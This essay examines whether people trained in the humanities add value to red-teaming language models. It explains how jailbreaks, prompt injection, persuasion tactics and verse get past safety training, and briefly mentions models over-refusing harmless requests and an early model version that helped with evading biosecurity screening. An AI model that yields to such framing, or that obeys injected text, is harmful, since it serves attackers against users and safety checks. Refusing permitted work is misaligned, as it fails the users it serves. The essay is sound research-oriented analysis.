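# The value of humanities expertise in red teaming language models

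## What is red teaming, and what could the humanities add to it?

Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find its failures before anyone else does. Armies first did this to their own war plans, and security specialists later did it to computer networks. AI companies now do it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Red teamers attack a language model mostly by writing to it, and the failures they find are usually also pieces of writing. Some people therefore think that poets, translators, linguists and rhetoricians should be good at this work, and that they might catch things that red teamers trained in computer security or machine learning would miss.

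### From war games to chatbots

Accounts differ on where the "red" in "red teaming" came from. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points to American Cold War exercises in which some officers played the Soviet Union. It also mentions a similar but older role, the Catholic church's Devil's Advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

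The question of who belongs on a red team long predates language models. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, looked for people with subject knowledge, a particular professional or cultural perspective, imagination, or a penchant for critical analysis. Among the ways red teams fail, it listed that a team playing a foreign adversary may not capture the adversary's culture and may produce a mirror image of its own side instead. A historian or translator might be well qualified for that role, though the board was drawing on experience and had no trial comparing different recruits.

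Computer security adopted the idea. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission, goes back to the 1960s and 1970s, according to The CyberWire, a trade podcast. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with setting up red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. This work took specialised knowledge, but after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, an attacker needed only ordinary language. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) observed this in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, after interviewing 28 people who were attacking models that winter. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

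### How a test runs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help with fraud. A tester first chooses a specific harm, such as helping someone build a fake bank page that collects passwords. The tester then sends an attack, which is one or more messages meant to get that help. The tester, or someone else, judges whether the output counts as a failure and reports it if it does. The developer then tries to fix the problem.

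After its first round of training, a language model will often comply with whatever a user asks. Developers therefore give it safety training, which uses examples of acceptable answers and ratings of the model's own answers to teach it to refuse certain kinds of request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this training should make it refuse.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often mention the two together. Someone plants text in material that the model will read, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

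An attack can also be single-turn, consisting of one message, or multi-turn, building up over a conversation. Research focuses heavily on single-turn attacks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks, and 19 of them worked on single-turn attacks. If a novelist or dramatist has an advantage, it presumably shows more over an hour's dialogue than in one paragraph, so single-turn attacks may be a poor way to detect it.

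The fixing stage gets the least attention. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused a new problem. They consider the exercise a performance without these steps. There is little public evidence of repairs. In 2024 Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported to developers persisted, and that none of the six exercises they studied had stopped a model's release. Repairs can also lead to over-refusal, where a model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The same survey mentions models that would not tell a user how to buy a can of coke.

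### Counting successes

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks whose output the judge labels unsafe ÷ attacks attempted

A tester sends 50 attacks, and the judge labels 12 of the outputs unsafe.
The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 50, or 24%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate can rise without any attack getting better. Many studies count a harmful request as a success if any attempt at it worked, so making more attempts can raise the rate. If an attack works with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

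The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. Researchers reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, but they drew 392 responses per request with their own method and one with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison of 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. Anyone who reports that a fable or a sonnet gets past a model's refusals should therefore say how many times they tried it and how many times they tried the plain request.

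The judge is another source of error. Reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that labels each output safe or unsafe. Write α for the true success rate. The rate that a study should expect to report is

(share of unsafe outputs the judge catches × α) + (share of safe outputs it wrongly flags × (1 − α))

If a model fails on half of all attacks, and a judge catches 90% of the unsafe outputs but also flags 30% of the safe ones, the reported failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on each of two equally safe models but reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on each. A judge's mistakes can also vary with the style of attack. The researchers suspect that gibberish attacks draw confused answers, which judges then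 count as successes. A judge could plausibly misread an answer written as an allegory too, either missing an unsafe one or flagging a safe one.

### One name for many exercises

People mean different things by red teaming. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, five by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and found little agreement on purpose, staffing, method or reporting. Some teams were handpicked experts in fields such as law, health care or national security. Others were crowds hired online or recruited at an event. Others used language models as the attackers, which is the most common form of automated red teaming.

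These teams worked under different conditions. Crowdworkers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes had versions of the model without its safeguards. The conditions affected what people found. With little time, some crowdworkers kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce and left harder ones alone.

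The research literature is just as mixed. Of the 104 papers in the survey, only 20 relied on people writing attacks and reading outputs by hand. Another 42 added AI to that process, usually to generate test cases. In 14, a program altered a prompt repeatedly until an attack worked, and 28 targeted a particular component, such as the training data or the model's handling of a rarely used language. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues regard as beyond dispute, such as leaking private information.

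Practitioners describe the work in equally varied ways. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated it as a search through a vast space of possible prompts and two as detecting offensive or contradictory content. In *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, staff at outsourcing firms spoke of simulating an adversary to expose technical risks, while one participant compared the job to moderating content on the internet.

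Whether writers are good at red teaming depends on the exercise. One that gives people forty minutes to extract any offensive sentence rewards speed and shamelessness. Searching for a string of characters that disables refusal rewards programming skill and computing power, and a poet's skills would be of little use. A months-long study of whether a model flatters a dictator or garbles a religious text might reward a historian's knowledge. Feffer and colleagues report that in all six exercises, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. That is a good argument for red teaming, but not for using any particular profession, since language models did some of the attacking.

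### What "humanities expertise" could mean

Humanities expertise is trained skill in making, analysing or interpreting language and culture, as in literature, linguistics, rhetoric, philosophy, history and translation. Gillespie and colleagues list psychology and the other social sciences separately, but advocates of humanities expertise tend to borrow results from those fields. A favourite example is a catalogue of persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues assembled from the social sciences. Inie and colleagues note that an automatic tool built on it outperformed more algorithmic jailbreak methods. This result shows that knowledge about people can be useful in red teaming, but it is weak support for hiring people trained in the humanities.

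The example is more complicated still because a program applied the techniques. The phrase "humanities expertise" conflates a trained person, a technique anyone can learn, and the judgement needed to recognise a harm.

People can use a technique without being experts in it. Stylistic rewriting, for example, puts a request into another literary or rhetorical form while keeping its aim. A poet can do this, but so can an engineer with a rhyming dictionary or another language model. If requests in verse succeed more often than the same requests in prose, the experiment has exposed a weakness in the model, but it has not shown that the tester needs a poet. Technical researchers already rewrite prompts constantly, though they don't always respect the craft. One interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that "it is all about rewriting prompts" and that such work contributed little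 technically.

Red teaming requires judgement both in deciding what to test for and in deciding what, if anything, is wrong with an output. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova's team judged that, of the ten requests in that category, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if fulfilled, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Their careful interpretation of the requests against the policy overturned a headline result. The team works at Microsoft, which is a reason not to assume that only humanities departments teach this skill.

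Humanities techniques, judgement and trained people need separate evidence, because evidence about one does not carry over to the others. To test a technique, researchers can compare a plain request with a rewritten one, and it hardly matters who did the rewriting. To test judgement, they need to show different readers the same outputs and compare what each reader notices. Only a comparison of testers can show whether the trained person adds something, and much of the case for such people rests on weaker grounds. Gillespie and colleagues, for example, point out that employees who red team may have little linguistic, historical or ethical training. But their essay presents no new data, and a gap in training is a reason to look for missed failures but does not show how many there are. In *DAMAGeR*, a conference tutorial, Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025) "strongly believe" that effective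 red teaming needs broad participation. They may be right, but they offer this only as a belief.

The main question is whether people trained in the humanities, given equal time and access, find failures that technical red teamers do not. Time and access must be equal because a linguist with six months and an unguarded model will outdo an engineer with forty minutes and a public chatbot, whether or not linguistic training helps. The failures must also be new, because a group's total does not show what it adds. Suppose the technical red teamers find 40 failures in a week and a group of poets finds 25. The poets add nothing if all 25 are among the 40, but if ten are new, the model's owner gains those ten unique finds even though the poets found fewer failures overall.

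## Who sits on red teams now?

Whether a poet or a historian would add anything to a red team depends on who is already on it. Developers disclose some of this in their calls for outside testers and in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. Researchers have learned more by interviewing red teamers. In OpenAI's documents, biologists and security specialists are much easier to find than anyone trained in the humanities.

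### The system cards of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes outside testers suited to that danger. Irregular, a security company, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools, ran 1,810 prompt injections against it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

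Language models wrote many of the attacks on this model, including the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. One of these attacker models was an in-house model called GPT-Red. For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI simulated difficult users in extended conversations. People also attacked the model. In the card's opening overview, OpenAI mentions "adversarial human red-teaming" and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, but doesn't give the testers' fields there.

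Much more is public about the biology testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. One early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although versions with the full production safeguards always refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The testers' speciality, time and access are therefore public, as is what OpenAI changed as a result, and the same details would be useful for a team of linguists.

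A company recruits testers for the dangers it has decided to track. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three in its contents: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which concerns how well models can do AI research. OpenAI has advertised for a biosafety red teamer with "broad and deep" expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined ChatGPT Agent, its team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, according to OpenAI.

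Historians have no obvious role in any of this. But OpenAI also tests how GPT-6 Astra handles violence and self-harm. It notes that in the hardest of these cases, there is usually no single message that reveals what the user intends. The model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Clinicians are obviously suited to testing this, and a playwright might be too.

### Earlier rounds

OpenAI has used outside testers since at least early 2022, when it asked experts to try DALL·E 2, its image generator. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red teaming as mostly manual. The company brought in outside experts again for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 it paid more than 100 of them to test GPT-4o, according to ConductAtlas' *External Red Teaming Disclosure*, a website's summary of that model's system card. That figure doesn't show whether any of them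 were translators.

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that they value outside testers for their knowledge of regional politics and cultural contexts, as well as of technical fields such as law and medicine. A historian of the relevant region could fit that description well. Their example of such expertise, though, is a group of scientists who helped assess whether the o1 models, an earlier OpenAI family, could write protocols for biology experiments.

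Another of their examples is more literary. Testers of DALL·E found that "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Poets often look for likenesses between unlike things, but so do people with no literary training, so the example can't show whose training helped.

### The fields OpenAI asked for

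A recruitment notice gives a longer list of fields. OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 and took applications until 1 December. It had previously consulted experts ad hoc, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported at the time, and now wanted a standing pool that it could call on throughout a model's development. Some members might work only five to ten hours in a year. The notice names 26 fields of interest, which fall roughly into five groups:

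| Group | Fields named in the notice |
|---|---|
| Natural science and health | Chemistry, biology, physics, healthcare |
| Computing | Computer science, cybersecurity, steganography (hiding messages), human-computer interaction, biometrics, AI alignment |
| Social science and the professions | Cognitive science, political science, psychology, economics, anthropology, sociology, education, law, finance |
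| Language | Languages and linguistics |
| Named after a harm or a use | Persuasion, fairness and bias, child safety, misinformation and disinformation, political use, privacy |

In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson complain that OpenAI's list "noticeably lacks the humanities". Both work at the University of Leeds, Waddington in the School of History. Their main worry is that models refuse legitimate historical material.

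The complaint that OpenAI's list omits the humanities goes too far, because the list includes linguistics, which is a humanities subject on most definitions. OpenAI also named fluency in more than one language among its selection criteria. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson still include language among the domains they think the omission leaves exposed.

Two other entries, anthropology and persuasion, come close to the humanities. Universities usually count anthropology as a social science. Persuasion resembles rhetoric, but OpenAI may have meant a danger to measure in the model rather than a skill the tester needs. The sample persuasion tests in its notice measure how well one AI system can persuade another to say a secret word, donate money or support a political proposal, so the tester needn't be persuasive. A rhetorician might still be good at designing such tests.

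The complaint does hold for literature, history, philosophy and translation, which the notice doesn't list, and for rhetoric, which it doesn't list by name. But OpenAI wrote that its interests were "not limited to" the fields it listed, and it required neither technical ability nor experience with AI, so a medievalist could have applied. The notice is three years old, and OpenAI wrote it before anyone had joined, so it doesn't show whether any medievalist applied or ever got a model to test.

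There is less evidence about Anthropic's red teams. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson quote a June 2024 policy that refers to "domain-specific, expert teaming" and object that it doesn't mention academics. But an expert may be an academic, so the phrase doesn't settle whether academics take part. Feffer and colleagues found differences in staffing, so OpenAI's practice can't be assumed to hold at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta.

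### The people who build the test sets

Much red teaming draws on public datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the choices of the people who create these datasets affect tests they had no part in. To find people who make and reuse them, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched two online repositories, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and identified 107 candidates. They ranked these by measures of popularity such as downloads and citations, sent 76 invitations and interviewed the 22 people who accepted. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

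All 22 had a background in computer science, though they came from eight countries. Fifteen were doctoral students, and the rest included an undergraduate and a high school student. None reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although some had done so on other projects. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery, and another with cognitive scientists.

Participant P08, a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore who had worked with cognitive scientists, thought that red teaming could "naturally collaborate with humanities and social science scholars", whom he described as "more sensitive to certain ideas" than computer scientists. He also complained that rewriting prompts contributed little technically.

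His two opinions are compatible, because he wanted the scholars as judges. He mentioned them when discussing kinds of harm that machines can't assess reliably. His example was instructions for making poison gas, which a chemist would need to assess. He had little regard for the rewriting, the part where a novelist would expect to be useful. Advocates of humanities expertise can fairly cite him in favour of outside judges, but not in favour of having writers compose the attacks.

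Without outside colleagues, the interviewees settled questions of law and culture themselves. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used dataset, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the ones that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third, working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law there differed from the law at home. Those who reused datasets mostly kept the datasets' definitions of harm.

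A lawyer or an anthropologist might have decided any of these cases differently, though the interviews can't show that the decision would have been better. Computer scientists also noticed some cultural problems on their own. A research engineer in South Korea pointed out that "that's a good question" is a common reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. Noticing this takes familiarity with both languages, which many people have without a humanities degree.

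The researchers found candidates through datasets and code repositories, which limits what the study can show about AI companies because people who publish datasets are mostly academics. Of the 107 datasets and repositories, 39 came from academia alone, 34 from collaborations between academia and industry, and 19 from industry alone. The researchers invited 16 people in industry, and three accepted. Their search would have missed people whose work is confidential, such as a historian testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement.

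Twenty-two is also a small number from which to conclude that something never happens. If one dataset author in eight worked with a humanities scholar, a random sample of 22 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty:

(7/8)^22 ≈ 0.05

This sample wasn't random, either. The study is good evidence that academics who create popular red-teaming datasets seldom work with humanities scholars, but it offers almost no evidence about the laboratories' own teams.

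### Experts inside organisations

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, among them company red teamers, engineers who did red teaming as a second job, outsourced testers and university researchers. Only one was an outside expert, whose field was risk and crisis management. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

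Some of the teams were very junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers attacked a system defended by 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Two company employees who tested for racial and religious bias were 19 and 20 years old. The researchers list ages and roles but not degrees, so some of these people may have studied philosophy, but it seems safe to say that nobody chose these red teamers for long scholarly experience.

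Organisations brought in experts for particular subjects, such as public affairs professionals to look for ideologically unacceptable output. The task then determined what the experts could do. A risk and crisis specialist who tested a government chatbot, for example, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

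At a social media company, four employees divided a keyword list between them and kept their discussions to the words they were assigned. A reader trained in political language might notice an insinuation that uses none of the listed words, but would have nowhere to record it in this kind of test. The lists partly reflect Chinese regulation, and testers elsewhere may have more freedom. Still, an organisation can hire an expert and then set a task that doesn't use their expertise.

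Experts can also be wrong about users. A company building a therapy chatbot had psychologists help during the mock-up and testing stages. An engineer there said that the psychological questionnaires were sound in themselves, but that users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from a chatbot. The company later shortened them. Ren and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes let an expert's view replace the users' own. The same could happen if a company asked a literature professor how teenagers would take a chatbot's joke.

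The interviews do contain an argument for outsiders. One researcher said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults its training suggests, and become less creative. A translator would avoid this problem, but so would an engineer from another company. Either may also arrive too late to change much. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a finding about the basic design is expensive to act on and unwelcome.

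### What public documents can establish

Outside testers can't freely report who did what. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes OpenAI's answers about how it handles outside evaluations. Results from red teaming before release fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. Evaluators may publish independently after OpenAI reviews and possibly redacts their text. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it, but has the final say on what goes into a system card.

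The Red Teaming Network's members work under similar terms, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. So if a system card doesn't mention a field, that is only weak evidence that nobody from the field took part.

Even where a company labels its red teamers by field, counting the labels could understate or overstate the number with humanities training. An expert on misinformation may have a doctorate in history, while someone listed under linguistics may spend her days writing software to analyse speech. The count also would not show whether those people wrote attacks, judged outputs or advised on policy.

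When a named organisation publishes its own account, as SecureBio did, readers know which speciality examined the model and for how long. In its 2023 notice, OpenAI asked for linguists but did not list historians. No one can work out from documents like these what share of any laboratory's red team has humanities training.

A developer could publish that share without revealing any attacks. For each exercise, it would need to state how many testers had each kind of training, how many hours and what access each group had, and how many failures only that group found.

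## Why does the wording of a request change what a model refuses?

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer the same request in another, which is largely why skill with language is useful in red teaming. Researchers can partly explain why this happens. Developers train a model towards several aims that can conflict, and they use far fewer examples to teach it to refuse than to teach it language.

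### Two weaknesses in safety training

This explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. They named two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a model learns to predict how text continues and to follow instructions, as well as to refuse certain requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it conflicts with the first two objectives. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be required never to reveal who committed the murder in a detective novel. If a customer asks for a summary with one sentence per chapter, and the murderer confesses in the last chapter, the chatbot can't follow the customer's instruction properly without revealing the murderer.

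Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle kinds of requests that its safety training didn't cover. Suppose the bookshop's developers wrote all their examples of refusals in modern English, and a customer asks in Latin for the murderer's name. The chatbot can read the question because the text it first learned from included Latin. But it was never shown how to refuse a question in Latin, so it may answer.

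Wei and colleagues designed new attacks around each weakness. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, although the companies had used such examples in safety training. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of its accuracy. One attack stopped working on GPT-4 when they replaced a single phrase with a plain greeting.

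The three computer scientists also noticed that the models refused in professional prose, a pattern a literary critic might have spotted too. Asking for a different style therefore made a refusal a less likely continuation of the text.

Later researchers still use the two weaknesses to explain these failures, but not as settled fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for the failures as "insufficiently understood".

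### From spelling to genre

Linguists describe language at several levels, from the written form of words to their use in a social situation. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by these levels. The table applies the paper's five categories to the imaginary bookshop.

| Level | What the attacker exploits | At the bookshop | What a success would suggest |
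|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and script | The written form of the text | The customer asks in Morse code | Safety training covered only ordinary spelling |
| Vocabulary | Particular words or strings | The customer writes "malefactor" for "murderer" | The refusal depended on certain words |
| Grammar | The structure of a sentence | The customer leaves a sentence about the murderer unfinished | The habit of continuing text outweighed the refusal |
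| Meaning | What the task is | The customer asks for the characters sorted into innocent and guilty | The refusal covered one question, but not another with the same answer |
| Use in context | Role-play, persuasion and implication | The customer claims to be the novelist's editor | A change of situation altered what the model would allow |

Rao and colleagues say they use the linguistic terms by analogy, and some of their categories would surprise a linguist. Their example of a vocabulary attack is a string of near-gibberish that a program found by trial and error. Swapping in a synonym, as in the table, is closer to what most people would call a change of vocabulary. Wei and colleagues list synonyms among the ways to disguise a request.

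Poems fit the scheme badly. Rao and colleagues put them under both spelling and use in context, but not under vocabulary or grammar, even though poets choose unusual words and rearrange sentences. A genre affects several levels of language at once. A fairy tale, for instance, has stock phrases as well as a narrator, an audience and a reason for telling the story.

A narrative frame can exploit both weaknesses. Novelists have good reasons to ask how a character might commit a crime, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to them, so helpfulness competes with safety. The story may also look unlike anything in the model's safety training. A literary scholar could probably describe such attacks more accurately than the taxonomy does, though a better description won't necessarily help anyone find new failures.

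### Persuasion

Researchers have tested persuasion on language models more thoroughly than any other part of rhetoric. The catalogue of techniques mentioned earlier comes from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It contains 40 techniques in 13 groups, drawn from psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language technology. Literature departments also study two of them, storytelling and framing.

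Zeng and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to reword harmful requests using these techniques. They report success rates above 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten trials. An attack with only a 22% chance of working in each trial would succeed at least once in ten independent trials about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.78^10 is about 0.92.

A group including researchers at the Wharton School has since compared persuasive requests with matched controls. One member is Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* set out the principles they tested. In the first study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. To test authority, for example, they told the model in some conversations that a famous AI developer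 had said it would help, and in others that a man who knew nothing about AI had said so. Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%.

In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances, running 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. The models complied in 35.3% of conversations without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

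| Principle | GPT-4o mini, asked for an insult (2025) | Three newer models, asked about regulated substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: an expert is involved | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment: an easier request comes first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity: the user does a favour first | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity: time is short | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
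| Social proof: others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity: the speakers share a bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of a newer model and a persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The 16-point rise therefore applies to borderline requests, and persuasion might have much less effect on requests that models always refuse. A model scored the answers, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the human raters checked 70 conversations and that all the prompts were in English.

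In the 2026 study, the rates without persuasion run from 19% in the controls for liking to 57% in those for social proof, although the models and substances were the same and the control wordings were all supposed to be neutral. The researchers didn't design the controls to be compared with each other, and some differ in format as well as in the scene they set. Still, the choice of scene seems to matter at least as much as most of the principles do, so novelists' experience of inventing scenes may be of some use in red teaming.

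Commitment had the largest effect in 2026, but it is also the hardest to interpret. In the published example, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version starts with an easier question that the model answers. A model trained to continue text might keep complying because it has already complied earlier in the conversation, without anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

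Meincke and colleagues don't claim to know why persuasion works, but they think the most likely reason is that models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives leniently. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which strengthens the pattern. In Wei's terms, this would be a case of competing objectives. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, gives a similar explanation for social-pressure attacks. Rank may also matter between AI systems. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests.

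These experiments give only limited support for recruiting rhetoricians. Meincke and colleagues stress that everyone knows the tactics and needs no special expertise to use them. They call for more work by social scientists, particularly social psychologists. Two of them, Meincke and Shapiro, told Dolan that the most effective ways to use AI often "come from the humanities rather than the hard sciences", but they were talking about using AI in general, and the fields they then named were management, marketing and communications.

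Failed attempts at persuasion provide a better argument for skilled writers. Meincke and Shapiro said that newer models comply far less often when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to make the pressure less obvious by burying it in dull detail. Disguising persuasion this way takes more skill than claiming to be in a hurry, but none of these studies tested whether trained writers do it better than other people.

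### Text that acts as a command

In *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface* (2026), the literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum compares the way language models handle input to the American telephone network of about 1970, which carried voices and its own control signals on the same lines. John Draper, a hobbyist, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the tone that gave him an operator's privileges, so he could call anywhere for free.

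Language models have a similar problem because they receive both their instructions and the material to process as text. In a harmless example from Rao and colleagues, a developer sets up a model to translate English into Spanish, and a user enters an English sentence asking for a translation into Hindi. The model should translate that sentence into Spanish. If it produces Hindi, it has treated the sentence as an instruction.

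Kirschenbaum argues that the danger grows as AI agents browse the internet, since any text they read might act as a command. He points to an incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents shared tens of thousands of lines of text through notes and message boards, where one agent's writing could act as a prompt for another.

His argument explains prompt injection well, but jailbreaks less well. In a jailbreak, the user is normally entitled to give the model instructions, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking text for a command. The model has to decide which instructions to follow, and the two weaknesses Wei describes better explain why it decides badly.

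The telephone comparison doesn't obviously favour literary scholars, either. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, which required engineers rather than experts on conversation. Language models may be harder to repair this way, because acting on ordinary language is what makes them useful. If so, people will have to keep examining suspicious text. But Kirschenbaum also notes that the agents' reasoning logs from the incident are too vast for anything but AI to analyse, which leaves less for a human reader to do.

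Other humanities scholars have made related claims. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) had already called language "the most extensive attack surface in language modeling". *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* suggests that prompting may feel more familiar to literary critics than to computer scientists. But familiarity doesn't prove skill, and Lauren Goodlad remarks in UC Press' *Humanities in the Loop* that some literary critics leave the study of language use to scholars of communication, writing studies or linguistics. If attacks depend on how people use language with one another, a linguist may be better prepared for them than a critic.

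### What happens when a model reads verse

Verse can get past a model's refusals for several possible reasons. The model might not recognise a poem as a poem, might not work out what is being requested, or might understand the request and still not refuse. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find out which applied by examining the internal workings of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba.

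The team used 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 poetic versions written by another language model. As a model produces each word of an answer, it gives different weights, called attention, to the words that came before. The team recorded these weights for the first 50 words or word fragments of each answer, then reduced them to 72 averages covering different stages of the answer, parts of the model and types of word.

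A simple classifier could tell from these averages whether the request was in verse or prose, with 98.5% accuracy. Classifiers trained to tell whether the answer was safe or unsafe were right only about 66% of the time. For the poems, always guessing "safe" would have been right 53% of the time. Attention therefore predicted the literary form of a request much better than it predicted whether the attack would work.

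The 98.5% figure is weaker evidence of reading than it seems. Punctuation was the strongest clue to the form, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so a program could probably separate the two sets without understanding either. The figure shows that the model contains information about form, but not that it uses that information.

The unsafe answers are better evidence that the model could interpret the poems, because a model can't give harmful help requested in metaphors without working out what the metaphors mean. When Qwen3-14B gave that help, it had interpreted the poem well enough but failed to connect the meaning to a refusal.

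Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested which features of verse mattered. They examined sound, vocabulary, word order, rhyme, metre, form and imagery, categories taken from the literary theorist Yury Lotman. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed devices from poems that had got the model to comply and added them to prose that it had refused. No single device was decisive. Removing rhyme, for example, moved only five of the 30 poems towards refusal.

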